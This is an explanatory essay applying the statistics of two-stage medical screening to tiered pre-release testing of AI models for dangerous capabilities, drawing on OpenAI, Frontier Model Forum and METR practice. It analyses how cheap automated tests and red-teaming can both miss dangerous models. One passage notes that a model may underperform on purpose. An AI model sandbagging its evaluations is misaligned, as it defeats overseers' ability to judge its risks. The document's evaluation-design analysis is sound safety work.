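# Two-stage medical and statistical screening as a model for tiered AI capability testing

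## Two-stage screening and tiered AI capability tests

Two-stage screening is a way to find a small number of cases in a large group without giving everyone the best available examination. Everyone takes a cheap test, and only the people it flags go on to a slower, more expensive examination. Health services screen for HIV and for hepatitis B and C this way, and factories inspect goods in a similar way.

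Companies that build the most capable AI models now use something like two-stage screening. Before release, a new model goes through automated tests of whether it could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The company uses the scores to help decide whether specialists should spend days or weeks probing the model by hand. The theory of what resources such screening requires and what it misses is long established, but the AI practice is only a few years old, and developers are still settling its rules.

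### Screening and diagnosis

Screening means testing people who have shown no particular sign of illness, such as travellers crossing a border, while diagnosis means finding the cause of a patient's symptoms. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) simulates both situations for COVID-19. In the simulated hospital, where patients often arrive with symptoms, 20% carry the virus, compared with 0.05% of travellers at the border, most of whom feel well. A positive result on the same test is therefore far more likely to be correct in the hospital, because infection is more common there.

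The target condition is what the testers are looking for, here an infection. Everybody takes the first-stage test, which is cheap. In the simulation it is an antigen test, which gives a result on the spot within half an hour. The people it flags then take the second-stage assessment, which is expensive. Here that is RT-PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material and takes about a day. The reference standard is the best available way to find out whether somebody has the target condition, and researchers judge other tests against it.

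The reference standard for COVID-19 is again RT-PCR, which Pokharel and colleagues call the gold standard even though they assume it catches only 90% of infections. They also point out that published accuracy figures for antigen tests measure agreement with RT-PCR, so nobody has direct information on how accurately antigen tests identify who is infected. Medicine can tolerate this imperfect standard because most of the field uses the same one and has some idea of how large its error is.

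### Ten thousand people and one test

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Prevalence is the share of those tested who have the target condition.

In a group of 10,000 people, a condition with a prevalence of 1% affects 100. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of them and misses the other 10, who are false negatives. Of the 9,900 people without the condition, the test clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990.

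| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Test clears | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Someone who has just received a positive result needs to know how likely a flagged person is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, calculated from the top row of the table, and here it is 90 out of 1,080, or one in twelve. Sensitivity, calculated from the first column, is of little use to them because it measures how likely an ill person is to be flagged. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of the condition, here 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%.

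The general formula for the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

which with these numbers is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. Almost all of the denominator comes from healthy people. There are 99 of them for every sick person, so even a 10% error rate among them swamps the true cases.

The second stage exists because doctors who treated everyone with a positive result would treat eleven healthy people for every sick one. Giving everyone the expensive examination instead would take 10,000 examinations. Reserving it for the 1,080 people who were flagged cuts that number by 89%, and one in twelve of the people examined has the condition, rather than one in a hundred. The COVID-19 simulation shows similar reductions. For 100,000 people, Pokharel and colleagues found that the two-stage plan needs 16,400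 laboratory tests at the hospital's prevalence and 3,034 at the border's. Only about 35 of those 3,034 travellers carry the virus.

The second stage cannot recover the ten missed cases, however good the expensive examination is, because those people never take it. The scheme therefore misses a tenth of the cases it set out to find. The negative predictive value of 99.9% makes this easy to overlook, but it is high largely because 99% of the group were free of the condition before anybody took a test.

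Predictive values also depend on prevalence. The next table again uses 10,000 people and the 90% test, and changes only how common the condition is.

| Prevalence | People flagged | Chance that a flagged person has the condition | Missed cases | Chance that a cleared person has the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 | 8.3% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 69% | 200 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 90% | 500 | 10% |

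When the condition is rare, positive results need checking, but negative results are fairly reliable. At 50% prevalence, both are equally reliable, and one negative result in ten is wrong.

The table uses the same sensitivity for every group, but sensitivity often differs between groups. Pokharel and colleagues also hold it constant in their model, yet they quote a Cochrane review in which antigen tests caught 72% of infections among people with symptoms and 58% among people without. A figure from hospital patients would overstate the test's sensitivity at the border. AI developers risk the same error whenever they trust a test on a new model because it worked on the last one.

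### OpenAI's two kinds of evaluation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, is the fullest public description of a two-stage plan for AI. The second version, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. For instance, a model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to people with a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI may release it, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development.

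OpenAI's testing still follows this version in outline. A companion document for regulators, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied its flagship models in November, still groups the capability tests by the same areas and two levels.

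OpenAI calls the first-stage tests in this scheme Scalable Evaluations. They are automated and measure proxies, which are easier to test than the danger itself. For example, testers can't let a model help a terrorist carry out an attack, but they can ask it how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that surveys current practice, gives the example of an automated test with 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on the know-how of working in a virology laboratory.

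Each Scalable Evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. In screening terms, the indicative threshold is the cutoff, the first-stage score at or above which a case goes on to the second stage. The capability threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, so a model can be past one threshold but not the other. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for a related purpose.

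The second-stage assessments, which OpenAI calls Deep Dives, include red-teaming by human experts (specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model), consultations, biology laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Some of this work consists of human uplift trials, which compare volunteers who have access to the model with volunteers who don't. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search.

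OpenAI divides its tests for the familiar reasons of cost and speed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up, as automated tests can. According to the announcement, experts also use Deep Dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things, a role with no counterpart in the simple clinic. A Deep Dive may therefore examine one model, audit the first-stage test, or do both.

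### The stopping rule

Every model covered by the policy goes through the Scalable Evaluations before release. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and needs the matching safeguards, or it can ask for a Deep Dive if it wants more evidence. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, under OpenAI's policy the group "may" conclude that the model is below both High and Critical and advise no further action.

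That last provision, the stopping rule, is the closest parallel to screening. A model that scores below the cutoff can be released on the basis of the first test alone. If it has the dangerous capability, it is a false negative, like the ten people who went home undiagnosed.

But "may" makes the Deep Dive optional. The committee can order one for a model with low scores, or skip it for a model with high scores and go straight to safeguards. In a clinic, the result itself triggers the second test, whereas at OpenAI the committee reads the result and then decides what to recommend. Its recommendations go to the company's leadership, who can reject them.

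OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the machine-learning term for sensitivity, and precision is the term for positive predictive value. The 90% test in the 10,000-person table has a recall of 90% and a precision of 8%. OpenAI's framework sets no figure for either, and it could not set a fixed one for precision, which depends on what share of the models tested are dangerous.

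The closest public example of both stages is OpenAI's testing of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. On 1 September, after more evidence and additional evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, making it the first model the company had classified as Critical in cybersecurity. This looks like a flag followed by a confirmation 25 days later, but the example is imperfect because experts also contributed to the flag and OpenAI acted on it before the confirmation.

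### The Frontier Model Forum's sequence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has described its members' practice more generally, and it follows the same structure with an extra step. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. The tests are mostly automated, and the assessment takes days.

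A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply particular skills that an attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm. For example, experts might believe that amateurs fail to make biological weapons because they lack practical laboratory skill. Testers then use question sets, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials to find out whether the model can supply that skill. If an attacker using the model would still lack an essential skill, the bottleneck remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying.

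A threat simulation assessment recreates a large part of the attack with harmless substitutes. Novices attempt the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. For cyberattacks, the model may work alone against test software. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most realistic method, but so expensive that developers may be unable to apply it to every model. It suggests that some simulations might serve better as periodic checks on the risk from AI models in general.

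The developer goes only as far through the sequence as it needs to. For a model well behind the frontier, comparison with an older model is usually enough. If it isn't, the developer looks for a remaining bottleneck, and if it finds none, it turns to simulation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that in practice the kinds of assessment often overlap or run in parallel rather than following this order.

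Some developers screen models even before the first test. They set a minimum amount of training computation, and models below it skip these assessments unless they have a specialised purpose, such as modelling biological sequences. Models that the developer expects to stay well below the frontier on broad measures typically skip them too. The Frontier Model Forum considers this early screening sufficient evidence of lower risk. Its document does not report how often that inference has been wrong, which an epidemiologist would want to know.

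### How the parts correspond

Most of the vocabulary carries over without much force.

| Screening term | COVID-19 testing | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target condition | Infection | Capability at the High or Critical level | A dangerous capability that the developer has named in advance |
| First-stage test | Antigen test | Scalable Evaluations | Relative capability assessment |
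| Cutoff | A visible line on the test strip | Indicative threshold | The scores of an older model, or closeness to a level of concern |
| Second-stage assessment | RT-PCR | Deep Dive | Bottleneck assessment, then threat simulation |
| Reference standard | RT-PCR | None named | None agreed; threat simulation comes nearest |
| What sends a case onward | A fixed rule | The Safety Advisory Group's decision | The developer's judgment |

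The Forum's cutoff can carry old errors forward because a relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer cleared earlier. That clearance may have rested on a comparison with a still older model, and a mistake at the start of the chain carries into every later comparison. Clinics avoid this by going back to the reference standard from time to time. This practice relates to the bottom half of the table, where the correspondence is already loose.

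The worked example uses 10,000 people because estimating sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test flags, takes a fair number of true cases. An AI developer may know of only a few models above a capability threshold. Suppose it knows of five, and its automated test flagged all five. A test with a sensitivity of only 55% would do that about one time in twenty, so the result is compatible with a wide range of sensitivities. The five are also likely to be successive versions from one company with much of their training in common, so a test that works on one may work on the rest for the same accidental reason.

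Prevalence is another difficulty. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its November models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability, so these ratings were not rare among the models tested. For flagship models, the bottom row of the prevalence table is a better guide than the top one, and in that row the clearances need scrutiny. Testing a flagship resembles diagnosis more than screening, because the developer already has good reason to suspect that the model has the capability. The many smaller models that pass through the Forum's early filters are much more like the travellers at the border.

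AI capability tests have no agreed reference standard. A laboratory can determine, within a known error, whether a traveller was infected, but there is no equivalent way to establish whether a model would have let a novice build a weapon, and having a novice try to build one would be a crime. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to estimate real risk from the results of even its most realistic simulations. Zhang calls the field of evaluation "methodologically immature" and complains that developers often hide the details of their tests, which makes results hard to check or compare.

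People in the field disagree about which test results to believe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the regulatory companion document of May 2026, states that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. Such a test has a good negative predictive value and a poor positive one. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, holds nearly the opposite view. According to Zhang, he told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

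Both can be right about different failures. A high score can mislead because a model might do well on a written quiz and still be useless to an amateur at a laboratory bench. A low score can also mislead if the testers fell short at elicitation, the work of finding the right way to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI concedes this second point in the same document, treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It is hard to see how a lower bound rules anything out unless the tester leaves a generous margin above it.

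OpenAI has a committee decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, rather than applying a fixed rule, and describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is a decent case for this, because automated tests go wrong in ways that a committee can notice and a fixed cutoff can't account for. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that an unexpectedly low score may call for more testing, since it can mean that the set-up is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose. Doctors also use judgment, above all in diagnosis. The drawback is that nobody can work out the error rate of the whole scheme. The sensitivity of a two-stage plan depends on which cases go on to the second stage, and if that varies with the committee's reading of each case, the plan has no single sensitivity. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee would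 have decided differently if the release date had been further off.

A smaller difference is that an AI model can change while it is being tested, whereas a blood sample does not. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside assessment of the kind that OpenAI counts among its Deep Dives. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It found that an early variant, running without its external filters, rarely refused the requests in one of the group's tests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The update was plainly a good outcome, and it changed the model's safeguards rather than its capability.

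How much of the theory of two-stage screening still applies when there are only a handful of models to test, there is no reference standard, and a committee decides which models go on to the second stage? And does the objection that testers elicit a capability from a model through effort, whereas a medical test detects a disease that is already there, undermine the theory?

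## How errors combine when one test gates another

In the 10,000-person example, the cheap test missed ten of the 100 people who had the condition. The other 90 went on to the expensive examination, whose errors the example did not account for. Suppose, hypothetically, that this examination also has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It confirms 81 of the 90 true cases and clears 891 of the 990 healthy people who reach it. Together, the two stages find 81% of cases rather than 90%, but false alarms fall from 990 to 99. Someone with two positive results has a 45% chance of being ill, compared with 8% after one.

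To generalise, call the sensitivity and specificity of the first-stage test Se1 and Sp1, and those of the second-stage assessment Se2 and Sp2. The scheme finds a true case only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, so that a miss at one stage doesn't make a miss at the other any more or less likely, the probabilities multiply:

net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

A person without the condition can come out clear in two ways. Either the first-stage test clears them, or it wrongly flags them and the second-stage assessment corrects the mistake:

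net specificity = Sp1 + (1 − Sp1) × Sp2

The second stage can only remove positives from the first stage's results. Net sensitivity therefore can't exceed the first stage's sensitivity (Se1), and it falls below Se1 if the second stage misses any of the true cases passed to it. Removing false positives raises net specificity, which can't fall below the first stage's specificity (Sp1).

Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, gives the example of a test with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity followed by one with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Using them in sequence raises specificity to 99.85% but lowers sensitivity to 76%. Gass recommends this trade-off to programmes that are close to eliminating a tropical disease, because few true cases remain and false positives can keep a population on medication long after it is needed. An AI developer deciding whether to release a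 model has more reason to worry about missed cases.

### Retesting the people who test negative

Anyone with that worry can turn the plan round and give the second test to the people whom the first one cleared. A true case then slips through only if both tests miss it, but a healthy person has to pass both tests to come out clear:

net sensitivity = Se1 + (1 − Se1) × Se2

net specificity = Sp1 × Sp2

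Pokharel and colleagues compared the two plans for COVID-19. They assumed 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity for the antigen test, and 90% and 98% for the laboratory test. The last column of the table covers 100,000 hospital patients, a fifth of them infected.

| Plan | Net sensitivity | Net specificity | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigen test only | 70% | 97% | 0 |
| Laboratory test only | 90% | 98% | 100,000 |
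| Retest the positives | 63% | 99.94% | 16,400 |
| Retest the negatives | 97% | 95.06% | 83,600 |
| Both tests for everyone, both must be positive | 63% | 99.94% | 100,000 |
| Both tests for everyone, either may be positive | 97% | 95.06% | 100,000 |

Retesting only the positives misses 7,400 of the 20,000 infected patients, compared with 2,000 for the laboratory test alone, but produces only 48 false alarms. Retesting only the negatives misses 600 but produces 3,952 false alarms. It also saves little laboratory work, because most people test negative on the first test.

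To retest the negatives in AI, a developer would require safeguards for any model with high automated scores and send the low scorers to expert red-teaming. OpenAI's policy allows this, because a committee chooses which models get a Deep Dive. This seems a sensible use of experts' time for flagship models, but a waste of it for the many small models well behind the frontier.

Giving everyone both tests is no more accurate than retesting selectively, as the last two rows show. The order of the tests doesn't affect accuracy either, so the cheaper one goes first to save money. In *Evaluation of nine HIV rapid test kits*, Bassey, Bond and colleagues (2015) compared testing everyone twice with retesting only the positives, using 528 stored blood samples in Nigeria and a third kit to settle disagreements. They found no significant difference in accuracy, and retesting only the positives cost about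 half as much. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on cost, because the study accepted HIV-positive samples only if they contained plenty of antibody. Such samples are easy to detect, so the study was unlikely to reveal a loss of true cases.

### Two blood tests for cancer

In *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated using a cheaper test to gate a more expensive one in 617 patients with newly diagnosed cancer and 580 people without it. The first test, OncoSeek, costs $80 and measures seven proteins in the blood. The second, SeekInCare, costs $750 and combines those protein results with features of the DNA fragments circulating in the blood.

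| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OncoSeek alone | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| SeekInCare alone | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| SeekInCare only for those OncoSeek flags | 39.9% | 99.3% |

The gate cut false alarms from 9.0% of healthy people to 0.7%. It also lost a fifth of the cancers that OncoSeek had found.

Geng and colleagues then simulated the screening of five million people aged 50 or over, 1.9% of them with cancer. They lowered every sensitivity estimate because a rival test had done much worse in ordinary screening than in a study of known patients. In the simulation, the two-step plan found 21,280 cancers for $714 million. Giving everyone SeekInCare found 32,015 for $3.75 billion, so each extra cancer cost about $283,000 to find. Geng and colleagues call the two-step plan's performance "comparable", but it finds a third fewer cancers. Several of them work for SeekIn, the company behind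 the tests, and the healthy group included employees and their parents. That group was also nearly eight years younger on average than the cancer group, which may have inflated the specificity. But all 1,197 participants had results from both tests, so it is possible to check whether the tests' errors were independent.

### When two tests miss the same cases

OncoSeek and SeekInCare tended to miss the same cancers. If their errors had been independent, the net sensitivity would have been 49.9% times 60.0%, or 29.9%, but it was 39.9% in the study. SeekInCare caught 60% of the cancer patients overall, but about 80% of those OncoSeek had flagged and only 40% of those it had cleared. This is partly because SeekInCare reuses OncoSeek's protein results. It is probably also because large tumours release more of everything blood tests measure, which makes them easier than small tumours for any blood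 test to find.

Conditional dependence is the tendency of two tests to err on the same cases. The word "conditional" matters because in a mixed group any two decent tests agree more often than chance, simply because both respond to the disease. The dependence is the extra agreement that remains among people who all have the disease, or who are all free of it. Its usual measure is the covariance. Among true cases,

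covariance = share of cases that both tests flag − Se1 × Se2

and the rule for the gate becomes

net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + covariance

The covariance for the cancer tests is 0.10. Covariance has an upper limit because two tests can't both flag more cases than the less sensitive one flags. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives this limit as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. The limit for the cancer tests is 0.20, so their dependence was about half of the maximum. Covariance also has a lower limit, because the share of cases that both tests flag can't be less than zero or less than Se1 + Se2 − 1.

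Suppose two tests each have 90% sensitivity. The share of true cases that both flag must then be between 80% and 90%. It is 81% if their errors are independent and 90% if they miss exactly the same cases. At 90%, using the first test as a gate adds no missed cases, because the second test would have missed the same ones even if everyone had taken it.

Dependence among healthy people does harm instead. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, write the net specificity of a gate as

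1 − [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + covariance among non-cases]

If both tests raise false alarms about the same people, the second corrects none of the first one's false alarms. The next table shows the extremes for two hypothetical tests with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Plan | Errors | Net sensitivity | Net specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the positives | Independent | 81% | 99% |
| Retest the negatives | Independent | 99% | 81% |
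| Either plan | Fully shared | 90% | 90% |

When the errors are fully shared, the second test might as well not exist.

Analysts nevertheless usually assume that the tests' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that this keeps the mathematics simple, and that manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. The same paper gives an example where each test may be more likely to miss the cases that the other detects. A laboratory test for the COVID-19 virus works early in an infection, while antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may have gone. A scheme that required both results to be positive would miss many true cases.

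The assumption that errors are independent is most likely to fail when the same test is repeated. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, looked at 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first round caught nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive in either round should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Sensitivity stayed at 90% because the second round missed the same cancer as the first. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. Still, the test detects blood, so it would miss a tumour that isn't bleeding however often the patient took it.

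A survey of epilepsy in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, screened people in three stages. Census workers asked a senior member of each household two questions about convulsions. Anyone flagged got a longer questionnaire, and those who still looked like cases saw a clinician. *The validation of a three-stage screening methodology for detecting active convulsive epilepsy* (Ngugi, Bottomley and colleagues, 2012) reports that clinicians also interviewed 4,442 people regardless of their earlier answers. These interviews identified 35 cases, of which the three stages had found only 17. Sensitivity fell from 57.1% after the first stage to 51.4% after the second and 48.6% after the third, while specificity rose from 97.7% to 100%.

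Of the 18 missed cases, 15 were lost at the household questions. Ngugi and colleagues interviewed 13 of these people about stigma, and all 13 scored high, compared with a third of the other people with epilepsy. They suspect that families hid the condition from census workers, who were often neighbours, but told a clinician who might help. The stages did not share these errors. This is the most damaging way for a gate to fail, because the expensive clinical stage could have found the missing cases but those people never reached it.

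### Shared false alarms in HIV testing

HIV programmes have done more than most to choose tests whose errors don't overlap. The World Health Organization recommends diagnosing HIV only after three different tests in a row are positive. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum standard for each test as 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

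Cameroon, where 2.7% of people have HIV, has moved from two tests to three. If the tests just met the minimum and their errors were independent, one positive result there would mean a 58% chance of infection. Two would raise it to 98.6%, just below the 99% the World Health Organization asks for, and three would raise it above 99.9%. Requiring three positive results would lower net sensitivity to 97%.

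Cameroon's scheme does not allow a third test to turn one positive and one negative result into a diagnosis, because this would cause many more wrong diagnoses. If errors are independent and each test has 98% specificity, about eight in a million uninfected people would test positive three times in a row. If two positives out of three were enough, nearly 800 would be wrongly diagnosed.

All these figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, but Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, found that real tests share errors. They ran eight rapid tests on samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. The Vikia test wrongly flagged 61 uninfected samples, and the Determine test also flagged 46 of them. Determine flagged about 8% of uninfected samples overall, so if its errors were independent of Vikia's, it would have flagged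 about five of the 61. The study deliberately included samples that had given unclear results in the clinics, which probably inflates the overlap.

In Conakry, Guinea, this pair of tests had a positive predictive value of 98.3%, even though each test had a specificity of at least 99%. Some manufacturers relabel one another's products or use the same viral proteins, so two brands can be nearly the same test.

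Tests that work in different ways can also share false positives. Mathevon and colleagues tested sheep for a bowel infection using two blood tests for antibodies and one test for bacterial DNA in droppings. The results of the two antibody tests depended strongly on each other, as expected. But in the statistical model that best fitted the data, the DNA test also shared false positives with both antibody tests.

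Countries therefore check whether HIV tests share false positives before choosing which to combine. Accrombessi and colleagues collected such studies from 14 countries, and nine had found at least one uninfected sample that two tests wrongly flagged. Some pairs of tests shared false positives in Mali but not in Zambia, so one country can't rely on another's results. In Cameroon, Awoh, Takou and colleagues tried eight tests on 100 uninfected samples and found one sample that two of the tests wrongly flagged (*Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, 2026).

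A study of that size can detect only a large overlap. Reaching the 99% target in Cameroon requires that fewer than about one in 3,700 uninfected people test positive on all three tests, but finding no overlap in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. An AI developer with only a handful of models to compare can rule out far less.

### Panels where one high score is enough

Many AI developers use a panel of cheap tests at the first stage. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for companies whose models are behind the leaders. It lists eight example benchmarks, which are standard automated tests. Four measure general ability, two cover laboratory biology, one covers finding software flaws, and one covers programming as a sign that a model could speed up AI research. The company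 fills in a limit for each benchmark.

If a model reaches any of the limits or has had special training on chemical or biological data, the company must begin more intensive evaluations and adopt the safeguards that the results require.

This is the rule for retesting negatives, extended to more tests. If n tests for the same danger have equal accuracy and independent errors, then

panel sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se)ⁿ

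panel specificity = Spⁿ

Three hypothetical tests, each with 80% sensitivity, would together catch 99.2% of dangerous models if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they all missed the same ones. If each test had 90% specificity and errors were independent, all three would clear only 72.9% of harmless models, and all eight in a set of eight such tests would clear 43%.

Using a panel of tests as the gate can catch some of the dangerous models that a single test would miss. If the second stage has 90% sensitivity, the scheme finds 72% of dangerous models when the gate is a single test with 80% sensitivity, and 89% when it is a panel of three such tests that are independent. The panel takes more expert time because it sends 27% of harmless models to the second stage instead of 10%.

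METR's panel would fall well short of this ideal. Its benchmarks cover different dangers, so a biology quiz does little to catch a model that is dangerous only at hacking. Testing for each hazard adds false alarms for every model, but adds sensitivity mainly for that hazard. The scores also tend to rise together as models become more capable overall, so eight benchmarks provide much less information than eight independent tests would.

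METR sets the limits conservatively because it regards simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy" for dangerous abilities. The template's example limits are below what the best models of early 2024 scored, and most models released now would probably exceed some of them. A company that kept those limits would send almost every model to the second stage, so the gate would save it very little testing.

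### What cheap AI tests and red-teaming both miss

How many more dangerous models an AI developer misses by using a gate depends on why the cheap first-stage tests miss them and whether experts would miss the same ones. METR's template helps in assessing this because it describes the methods of both stages.

The stages differ most in prompting and tools. At the first stage, a company may let the model reason in writing before it answers, or take its most common answer over several attempts. If the company tests the model as an agent, it should also try different supporting software. The second stage requires the kind of serious effort that an attacker with full access to the model might make, using whatever prompts, tools and teams of cooperating models work best. A model that can plan a cyberattack only with the right software around it could therefore look safe on a written quiz but prove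 dangerous in the second stage. If it is cleared after the quiz, the experts never see it, and misses like this make up most of the elicitation gap. The clinicians in Kilifi likewise never saw the families who had told the census worker nothing.

Whether refusals cause an error shared by both stages depends on which version of the model the company hands over. A model with safety training may decline dangerous questions and so score low on an automated test. Red-teamers who receive the same version will meet the same refusals, though a skilled one can sometimes persuade the model to answer. METR's second stage can include further training that makes the model attempt harmful tasks, which should remove most of this error.

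The two stages share almost all of their threat model, meaning the company's account of who might cause harm and how. Both stages in the template cover the same dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and anything the company adds. A model that is dangerous in some other way would pass both the benchmarks and the red-teaming. More hours of red-teaming won't catch it unless the experts are free to depart from the list, but an outside group with its own view of the dangers might.

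A company can also make the two stages dependent through how it briefs its experts. SeekInCare reuses OncoSeek's protein results, which saves $80 a patient and makes the two tests more likely to agree. Red-teamers who read the automated scores first and then concentrate on the areas where the model did well also save time, but they are less likely to find an ability that the scores failed to show.

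A second test can repeat the first test's false alarm if both are prone to the same error. If a model scores high on a written biology test only because it has memorised textbook answers, a second written test would probably flag it again, just as two HIV kits made from the same proteins can both give a false positive on the same sample. A trial in which volunteers attempt practical work with the model's help could show that the alarm was false.

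Suppose, for illustration, that cheap first-stage tests miss 20 of every 100 dangerous models, 15 because the testers gave the model too few tools and five because the danger was not on the developer's list. Sending every model to a thorough second stage would recover up to 15 of them, but none of the other five. If instead only five were missed for lack of tools and 15 because of the list, gating would cause at most five misses, and the developer would do better to spend the money on a longer list of dangers. A developer would have to put some models through both stages, whatever their first scores, to learn which case applies, as Geng and colleagues did with their patients.

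## Where to set the cutoff for the first test

The examples so far gave each test a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But most tests produce a score, such as the amount of blood in a stool sample or the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, and somebody has to decide which scores count as positive. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but sends more healthy people to the second stage.

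### The ROC curve

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 people have the condition, and that a test gives each person a score from 0 to 4.

| Score | People with the condition | People without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that someone with this score has the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 3 | 25 | 297 | 8.3 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 15 | 594 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 6 | 1,980 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
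| 0 | 4 | 6,930 | 0.06 | 0.06% |

The likelihood ratio compares how common a score is among true cases with how common it is among everybody else. A score of 3 turns up in 25% of the people with the condition and 3% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 8.3. Each possible cutoff gives a different test:

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | People sent to the second stage |
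|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 99% | 50 | 149 |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 25 | 471 |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 10 | 1,080 |
| 1 | 96% | 70% | 4 | 3,066 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of this second table, with sensitivity on the vertical axis, the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis, and one point for each cutoff. A test that flags people at random gives a straight diagonal line, and a good test gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner. Changing the cutoff only moves the tester along the same curve, so raising the curve requires a better test.

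Lowering the cutoff flags more people, and the slope of the curve between the two cutoffs is the likelihood ratio for the added group. Lowering it from 3 to 2 raises sensitivity by 15 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 6, a slope of 2.5. Lowering it from 2 to 1 raises sensitivity by another 6 points and the false alarm rate by 20, a slope of 0.3. The curve flattens because each added group contains a smaller share of true cases, and the tester has to decide when finding more of them no longer justifies the extra false alarms.

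### Weighing misses against false alarms

The classical answer is to flag a score when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative)

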